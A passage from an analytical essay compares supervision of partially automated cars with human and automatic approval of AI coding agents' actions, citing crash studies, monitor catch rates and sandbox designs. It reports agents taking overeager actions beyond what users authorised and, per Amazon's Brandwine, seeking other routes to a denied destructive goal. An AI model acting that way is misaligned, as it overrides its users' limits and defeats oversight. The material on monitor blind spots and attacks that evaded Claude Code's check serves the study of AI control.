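Users who once caught half of the dangerous actions are much safer with the new version, even though they have almost stopped checking. But users who once caught 95 per cent now let through nearly twice as many dangerous actions as before.

In general, an improvement backfires if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks:

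(1 − *c*₂) / (1 − *c*₁) > *f*₁ / *f*₂

Here 1 marks the old version and 2 the new one. Since people can miss at most 100 per cent of failures, a tenfold drop in failures can increase the number missed only if people used to catch more than 90 per cent of them. For a twofold drop, the threshold is 50 per cent.

In Koopman's example, one car misses half of all stop signs and another misses one in 1,000, so the first fails 500 times as often. Even if the second car's driver never catches a miss, the first car is safer only if its driver catches more than 99.8 per cent of its misses. An alert driver who expects trouble at every sign might do that.

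The testers in Anthropic's experiment started from a much lower catch rate. It fell from 17 to 5 per cent, so the share they missed rose only from 83 to 95 per cent. An agent that took 13 per cent fewer dangerous actions would offset that rise. The claim that better automation is more dangerous is therefore more plausible for drivers than for users who were catching little to begin with.

A weakness of the formula is that *c* depends on the failures as well as on the person. An improved agent may stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. The user's catch rate would then fall even if they read as carefully as before.

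### More use and worse failures

A low rate of uncaught failures can still produce more harm if people use the system more, or trust it with more dangerous work. If *n* is the number of actions and *s* the average harm from an uncaught failure, the expected harm is

*n* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *s*

Users whose uncaught failures fell from 0.5 to 0.09 per 1,000 actions might respond by giving the agent twice as many tasks and letting it work on live databases where each failure does three times the harm. Total harm would then be slightly higher than before (0.09 × 2 × 3 = 0.54, compared with 0.5), even though the agent is ten times as reliable.

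However, some of the harm from greater use replaces harm that would have happened anyway. A driver who uses partial automation for more of a trip drives less of it by hand, and people also crash when driving by hand. Estimating the added harm requires subtracting the harm expected from driving that part of the trip by hand, so the estimate depends heavily on this baseline.

### Crash rates with and without partial automation

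Nobody has published *f* and *c* for a car on the market. Crash records show only the combined effect of the car's failures, the driver's attention and the crashes the automation prevents.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS that analyses insurance claims, at first found signs of a benefit from partial automation. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) associated the Level 2 system on the Nissan Rogue with 12 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. That result was not statistically significant, and cars with the system accounted for only 2 per cent of the insured time in the study. HLDI studied the Rogue again in 2021 and no longer found a benefit. According to IIHS's (2024) summary of the later work, warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced these claims by 8 per cent, and adding partial automation did not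 reduce them further.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that partial automation could never prevent. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore covers only rear-end and lane-departure crashes reported to police in 17 US states. The table compares Rogues with partial automation to Rogues with only the matching crash-avoidance feature, which was automatic emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for lane-departure crashes.

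| | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Cars with partial automation did at least as well on slow roads as on motorways, even though drivers seldom use the system on slow roads and its lane centring works there only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference, so the motorway column alone is not good evidence for partial automation. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark.

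Cicchino found that BMWs had 11 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways with partial automation, but the margin of error ran from 32 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes, and these data contain no convincing evidence that it causes them either.

A real effect in either direction would be hard to detect. Cicchino did not know whether the automation was on during a crash, and cites a study in which Volvo drivers used theirs for only 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If drivers used a system for 20 per cent of their motorway miles, halving the crash risk while it was on would cut their motorway crash rate by only 10 per cent, and doubling the risk would raise the rate by 20 per cent. The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, so the results may not apply to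 newer systems.

Even a very good partial automation system could prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that the relevant kinds of crash on US interstates make up 6 per cent of all police-reported crashes. A system that drivers used half the time could prevent at most 3 per cent, and automatic braking already prevents some of those.

Automatic braking has a much better record. It was associated with 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes for Rogues on motorways, close to the estimates for US cars generally. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports newer HLDI results in which automatic braking alone cut property damage claims by 13 per cent, and a larger bundle of features that included it cut them by up to 39 per cent. The bundle also included adaptive cruise control, so the larger reduction can't be credited to emergency features alone. Automatic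 braking acts when the driver has failed to, so it does not need the driver to notice its failures.

### The NTSB's position

IIHS's president calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing on the two BlueCruise crashes, the board's head, Jennifer Homendy, also described such systems as mainly conveniences and contrasted them with automatic braking (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*).

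Unlike Cicchino's evidence, the NTSB's comes from two crashes. The board found that the San Antonio driver relied too much on the automation and that the Philadelphia driver probably did too. Their crashes show how a supervisor can fail, but they cannot show whether drivers crash more often with BlueCruise than they would without it.

National crash reports cannot currently show how much safety an inattentive supervisor adds. The NTSB says the reports are probably incomplete, because carmakers differ in how they learn about crashes and how many they report. Homendy said it would be unfair to conclude that Tesla's system is worse because it has more reported crashes, as Tesla is also much better at reporting them.

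### What Tesla compares its cars with

The size of the safety benefit Tesla claims for Full Self-Driving depends on the comparison group. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examines the company's figures for major collisions on highways. Cars using the system travelled 8.9 million miles per collision. That is about six times the 1.5 million miles for the average US vehicle, but only 1.8 times the 5 million miles for Teslas driven by hand with the safety features on.

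The US average is a poor baseline because it includes many old cars without modern safety features. Later Tesla figures, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), show that Teslas driven by hand without active safety features went about 855,000 miles per major collision, while the US average was 660,000. These Teslas appear 30 per cent safer than average with no help from the automation.

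Some of that gap may come from how Tesla counts crashes. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators complained that Tesla counts crashes of its own cars when an airbag deploys, but crashes of other cars when a vehicle is towed away, which includes milder crashes. They also objected that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over when the car swerves and crashes eight seconds later, the crash would count against the automation under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's.

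Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. It is better because it uses similar cars and the same crash sensors. Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents data supporting the company's request for European approval, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But the comparison did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and Tesla warns against reading the results as causal. For example, if drivers switched the system off in heavy rain, it would look safer even if it prevented no crashes.

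*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how much such choices can matter. In earlier Tesla reports, the crash rate with Autopilot on was 43 per cent lower than with only active safety features on. However, 93 per cent of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30 per cent of the other miles, and cars in a large US driving study crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it. After adjustment for road type, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the difference in roads alone would have made Autopilot look 37 per cent safer even if it had no effect on crashes.

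Koopman thinks a fair comparison might show that Full Self-Driving makes driving more dangerous, or might not, and outsiders can't reasonably conclude more than that. Koopman also mentions a claim that Super Cruise users had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, but the claim leaves out crashes that weren't the user's fault and has no comparison group.

### Choosing the baseline

Arguments about partial automation often go wrong because people answer one question with the baseline for another.

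| Question | What to compare the supervised system with |
|---|---|
| Should a driver switch it on? | The same driver steering by hand, in the same car and conditions, with crash-avoidance features on |
| Has a better version made people less safe? | The earlier version, with its more attentive supervisors |
| Does the supervisor help? | The same system with nobody supervising |

Manual driving is the right baseline for deciding whether to use automation, because it is the alternative. Telling whether an improvement has backfired requires comparing the new version with the old one. In the example where uncaught failures rose from 0.05 to 0.09 per 1,000 actions, suppose a person working alone would make 0.2 equally serious mistakes per 1,000. The new version is then worse than the old one, but both are safer than no automation. If the person would make only 0.02, neither version is worth using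 on safety grounds.

The crash studies by HLDI and Cicchino compare cars with and without partial automation, so they don't test the claim that better automation is more dangerous. Tesla's data come closer to testing it. The company says its collision results on non-highway roads improved from one year to the next, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the drivers, the roads and the amount of use may have changed along with the software.

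Crash data from driverless cars don't measure how much safety a supervisor adds either. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel, had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This shows that a system can do well without constant supervision, but not how a Level 2 car would do without its driver, because carmakers didn't design Level 2 cars to drive alone, as Waymo did with its cars.

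### What a person adds to an automatic check

Researchers can compare supervision with and without a person much more easily for AI agents than for driving. Anthropic's experiment recorded both a tester's answer and the automatic check's decision for each of 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts are enough to work out how many commands fell under each combination of answer and decision.

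| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught 937 commands (89.0 per cent), and the check and the tester between them caught 943 (89.6 per cent). The tester would therefore have added 0.6 percentage points to the check's catch rate, compared with the 76 points that the check would have added to the tester's.

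People caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the commands the check missed also tended to look harmless to people. When two layers of supervision tend to miss the same commands, they protect less than their separate catch rates imply.

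Some of the six may have been luck. Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused prompts at the same rate for reasons unrelated to danger, they would have stopped three or four of the 116 anyway.

Anthropic measured the testers and the software check separately. Testers who knew that software had already screened every command might have read even less carefully, or they might have read each command properly if they saw only a few doubtful ones. The 89.6 per cent is what the two would have caught between them if they had worked independently, so a real team could do better or worse.

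Auto mode does not combine them this way. It returns to manual approval when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude may also ask the user after a block. The user therefore sees actions that the check blocked, while actions it wrongly allows run without a prompt. Users would have had no chance to refuse the six commands that only testers caught, unless they were watching the agent as it ran.

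A more attentive person could add much more. Someone who caught half of the 116 would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5 per cent and halve the number of dangerous commands that got through. Improving the check can have a similar effect. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, Anthropic's changes cut the check's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. These were different attacks, and Anthropic had seen some of them while making the changes, but the reduction is far larger than the testers would have achieved.

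### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it at least 7 out of 10, and manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

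Users may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Sessions labeled "manual" may also have involved few human approvals, because many users have standing rules that spare them most prompts. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so part of the difference could come from the rules rather than from how carefully people read prompts.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, but suppose its systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The 6.3 per cent would then be 63 seriously harmful sessions and the 2.4 per cent would be 72, so auto mode would be slightly worse. An auto mode session may also contain more work, and so more chances to do harm, which would make its lower percentage more impressive.

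Even if this comparison were fair, it would show only that the automatic check is better than the people it replaced. To measure how much safety those people added, Anthropic would have to compare the manual sessions with similar sessions in which users had turned off all permission checks.

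## Ways to divide the work between person and machine

If the people who approve an agent's actions catch few of the dangerous ones, a company can take that job away from them, reduce it, or help them do it better. Driving researchers have considered the same options for longer. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) sorts their proposals into six areas.

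| Solution area | Example for drivers | Closest design for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervising role | Drive by hand, or ride in a driverless car | The agent works alone in a sealed-off environment |
| 2. Reduce the amount of supervising | Alternate between manual and automated driving | Software reviews routine actions; people alternate between work with and without AI |
| 3. Change how the role feels | The driver steers while the car quietly helps | None that matches closely |
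| 4. Train, select or reward supervisors | Points for good decisions about lane changes | Certification, training and planted errors |
| 5. Support the supervisor's thinking | Clear displays of what the automation is doing | Plans to approve, and questions before a decision |
| 6. Use the surroundings to show the system's limits | The car holds its lane more loosely where it is less capable | A preview of what a command will do to the user's own files |

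Cabrall and colleagues then checked 34 publications on supervising automation to see which areas they recommended. About 70 per cent or more addressed areas 5 and 6, roughly half addressed areas 2 and 4, and under 5 per cent addressed area 1. These counts don't show which approach works best. The researchers searched for ways to keep people attentive, so they were unlikely to find proposals to remove the supervising job altogether, which is area 1. Only two of the publications dealt with cars, and the three people who classified the publications agreed on the main area for only six.

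### Google's employees on the freeway

Google tested supervised automation before abandoning it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how, in autumn 2012, the company lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The employees merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them.

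Google's test users came to trust the car within weeks. One turned around at 65 mph to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that videos of the tests also showed people putting on makeup and sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company decided a couple of days after the nap to work only on cars that needed no human intervention.

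Google had considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but it knew of one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. It suspected that keeping a bored driver attentive was about as hard as building a car that didn't need the driver's attention. According to Business Insider, Krafcik said in 2019 that people are more likely to trust a driver-assistance system too much as it improves.

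Google's account helps explain its decision, but it describes striking incidents without saying how many employees behaved this way or how often. Google also wanted driverless cars so that it could serve people who can't drive. Cabrall and colleagues report that researchers who observed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road reached a similar view to Google's. They thought a person should either be driving, with at most steering or speed automated, or have no part in controlling the car.

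### Full automation or none

By the same argument, a company should let an agent work alone where that is safe and have people do the work everywhere else, so that nobody spends the day watching a system that is nearly always right.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made part of this argument in June 2026. He predicted that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop after weeks of false ones.

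Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for. Amazon holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for any outage it causes, even if the outage came from a script they never saw. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully. But unless they can also set the agent's limits, the policy could make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

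Brandwine offered experience and an analogy but no catch rates. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest, because customers can run far more agents on its cloud if people don't have to approve each action.

Three months earlier, Amazon had moved in the other direction by requiring extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI's help, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon was responding to four serious incidents on its retail website in one week, which Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. The two positions are compatible, because examining one finished change is a very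 different job from approving hundreds of commands.

### A bounded domain and proof of safety

Full automation needs a domain with clear limits. Waymo (2017) defines its cars' domain by place, driving conditions and type of road. SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Safety Report Is All About Reassuring Passengers* explains that passengers can't choose a destination outside the mapped area, and the software won't plan a route that leaves it. The online shop's developer could set a similar limit by giving the agent a copy of the code and no access to the live database or to customers' email addresses. Setting limits is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which is useful because it can use whatever accounts a task involves.

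Full automation also needs evidence that the system is safe with nobody watching. Waymo has some. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they don't have to report their mileage. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. An agent's good record in one company's code may likewise be weak evidence of its safety in another's.

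If an agent completes *n* typical tasks without causing serious harm, the highest plausible rate of serious harm is about 3/*n*, by a standard statistical rule. To show that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in serious harm, a company would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without any. It would have to repeat some of that testing for a new version of the model, which could behave differently.

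Long tasks make the standard harder to meet. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports an example from Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent (Garman put it at about 35). The example is too pessimistic for many tasks, because agents often correct their own errors.

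Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a product that uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to make agents follow rules. Such a proof could show that an agent will never issue a refund above a set amount, but not that the amount is sensible or that the company has thought of every rule it needs.

### Automatic review of an agent's actions

Most companies can't meet those conditions for all their work, so many use software to reduce the supervision needed. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, allows routine actions and either blocks risky ones or refers them to the user. It allows both actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. A separate model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, against the user's request. When it blocks one, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer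 way to continue.

Auto mode has spread quickly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, although some configurations, including the one for US health-privacy rules, still started with manual approval.

The review has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the full process.

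| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check much less annoying but also less safe. Out of 500 harmless actions, the filter alone would wrongly block about 43, while the full process would block two. But the full process also misses more than twice as many overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Anthropic's later figures, such as the 89 per cent of dangerous commands caught in the tester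 experiment, come from different sets of actions, so they don't show how much the check has improved.

An independent test also found many misses. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work would cause harm. Depending on which of six existing systems was used, 14.8 to 21.2 per cent of tasks ended in harm. One system was auto mode, but another company's model did the reviewing, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

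Anthropic sensibly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But auto mode shows no prompt for an action it allows, so the user may not learn that a change was high-stakes until after the agent has made it. The shop's developer could solve this by keeping the live database password from the agent and applying any database changes personally. Organisations can also add rules that make the check always block certain actions, even when a user has asked for them.

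### Sandboxes and narrower permissions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Like the boundary around Waymo's service area, it limits where the system can operate instead of checking each action, so it works just as well when nobody is paying attention.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task needing the network or the user's own computer breaks the isolation. The shop's agent could repair the payment code entirely inside a sandbox, but the repair helps customers only once somebody releases it. With a sandbox, a person therefore makes one important decision about whether to release the work, instead of many small ones along the way.

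Wu, Chen and colleagues combined a sandbox with automatic review. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records what changed. A separate model then judges those effects and either keeps them or restores the saved copy. Judging the effects helps because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. With Caper, 6.7 per cent of the 682 tasks ended in harm, less than half the rate of the best existing system. In a second test it blocked only 1 per cent of harmless tasks. But Caper can reverse only what happens inside the sandbox, so it doesn't help with tasks such as sending an email.

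Companies can also limit what an agent may do. Amazon uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and tighter limits generated for each task. The Next Web says none of this is foolproof. Brandwine has found that an agent denied permission for one destructive step may keep looking for other ways to reach the same goal, and that explaining why the step would cause harm works much better than only refusing permission.

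*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find out which permissions an agent needs for a task. The agent runs the task once with every permission, then once more for each permission, with only that one removed. An agent with 20 permissions would need 21 runs. If the agent still completes the task without a permission, that permission was unnecessary for that task. But two permissions may each be unnecessary only because the agent still has the other, so these runs don't show that the company can remove both. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission caused the failure.

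### Taking turns, and sharing the wheel

Automatic review reduces how many actions a person supervises. People also supervise less if they regularly do the work themselves. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who took back control for a while monitored the automation better afterwards than people who never did. They also describe an experiment that switched between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. In a simulator study, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed back control on a fixed schedule than when it did so after they had looked away from the road for too long.

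Mitchell and colleagues propose similar arrangements for people who oversee agents. Employers would rotate them between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and have them regularly practise the underlying skill unaided. The driving research supports this only indirectly, because it tested switches within a single session. It can't show whether a developer who codes by hand on Monday will catch more of an agent's mistakes on Tuesday. It still suggests that employers should schedule such practice in advance instead of waiting until someone seems distracted.

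The third area Cabrall and colleagues describe is changing how responsible the person feels. In one simulator study, drivers steered more steadily and safely when they and the car steered together through forces on the wheel. The design scholar Donald Norman suggested that a car could feel loose and wobbly to its driver while the automation kept precise control, so that the driver would take more care.

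Agents have no close equivalent to shared steering. A code editor that suggests the next line while the developer writes is a little like it, but the developer is still doing the work, not delegating it. No widely used agent seems to act less capable than it is, and there are good reasons not to build one that does. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that such a design is arguably deceptive. An agent that falsely reported uncertainty would also make its accurate reports less useful, because the user could no longer tell when to look closely.

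### Better-trained and better-informed supervisors

Training and rewards can change what supervisors do, at least in the short term. Cabrall and colleagues describe a simulated motorway drive in which the car steered and controlled its speed while the driver decided about lane changes. A game with virtual currency made the drivers more cooperative. But Cabrall and colleagues warn against expecting too much of training, because many classic experiments found that vigilance declined in young, highly trained and motivated operators. Related methods include Waymo's certification of its remote assistants and the planted errors that airports use.

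Mitchell and colleagues would also change the reviewer's incentives. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval or have a target for how much to approve. The shop's developer, who wants the payment bug fixed by the evening, fails the first condition, as does almost anyone who supervises their own agent.

The remaining two areas concern what a supervisor knows. Area 5 is about helping people understand what the automation is doing and will do next. In one simulator study, about half the drivers failed to respond properly to an emergency, and the researchers recommended clear warnings when the automation fails. Area 6 connects that information to the surroundings. One experimental display for adaptive cruise control continuously showed how close the car was to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap was closing, so drivers could see when the system was nearing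 its limits.

A permission prompt that shows only a command provides little of either. A better one might tell the user that the command will delete 40 files, six of which have no backup. Claude Code's automatic check already collects some facts of this kind for its own use: whether code is going to a public or private destination, and whether the user has unsaved work that a command could discard. Showing these facts to users seems an easy improvement, though it is unclear how many more dangerous actions users would catch.

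### Fewer and weightier decisions

A developer who spends five seconds on each of 200 prompts uses about 17 minutes, which is enough time to spend more than three minutes on each of five decisions. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want designers to save it for decisions that need human judgement. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report from a security conference, similarly recommends that companies automate high-volume, reversible work and require human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage.

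One such decision is whether to approve a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, but after approving one they may assume that the agent will follow it. Approval is much safer if software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

Batch review moves the decision to the end of a unit of work, when the person sees all the related changes together. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until a person has reviewed them. Seeing the changes together can reveal a problem that no single step would. But finished code can also contain silent defects, which the programmers in the Python experiment often missed, so batching helps more with approval fatigue than with missed defects.

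Recording one's own view first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer because one saw it before thinking. The shop's developer might write down that the double charge probably comes from the payment code and that the repair should not change customer records. If the agent then plans to change those records, the conflict is hard to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Both methods take time, so they suit five decisions a day better than 200.

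They add measures against tiredness, including compulsory breaks and shifts that divide a long task among several people. These don't rely on reviewers to notice their own tiredness.

The evidence for all these designs is uneven.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automatic review | Anthropic and outside researchers have measured its errors |
| Running commands in a sandbox before judging them | Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it on artificial tasks |
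| Showing people fewer prompts | Yan found no clear benefit in a short experiment |
| Approving plans | Many people use it, but there is no published catch rate for bad plans |
| Reviewing in batches | Working systems exist, but how many errors reviewers catch is unknown |
| Recording one's own view first | Proposed for agents on the basis of research on other AI advice |
| Rotation | Proposed for agents; the nearest evidence is from short tests of alternating control |
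| Regular practice without AI | Proposed |

Automatic methods have the best evidence partly because they are easier to test. Researchers can run a check on thousands of recorded actions in a day, but finding out whether rotation preserves a developer's skill would take months.

### Friction, and who checks the checker

Many of these designs deliberately slow people down, and people may not accept that. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Agent developers also have little commercial reason to slow users down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first. People who find a safeguard tiresome can often turn it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts, so a weaker safeguard may protect them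 more if they leave it on.

This is a strong reason to avoid asking about every action, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to software, because automatic checks also need oversight. A person has to choose the rules, decide how many misses are acceptable, and find out whether an update has made the check worse. When Apollo Research tested auto mode with attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Users would have been unlikely to notice either change in their own work.

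People who oversee the check can become complacent too, as Bainbridge warned about the operators who were supposed to notice when an alarm had failed. Their job is easier in one respect, because they can examine the check when they choose, with no agent waiting for an answer. But reading a small random sample of the actions it allowed is not enough. If one allowed action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 has only a 2 per cent chance of including one. They would do better to concentrate on the riskiest kinds of action and to test the check with planted dangerous ones. They can run thousands of these tests, which would tire a human reviewer but not an automated check.
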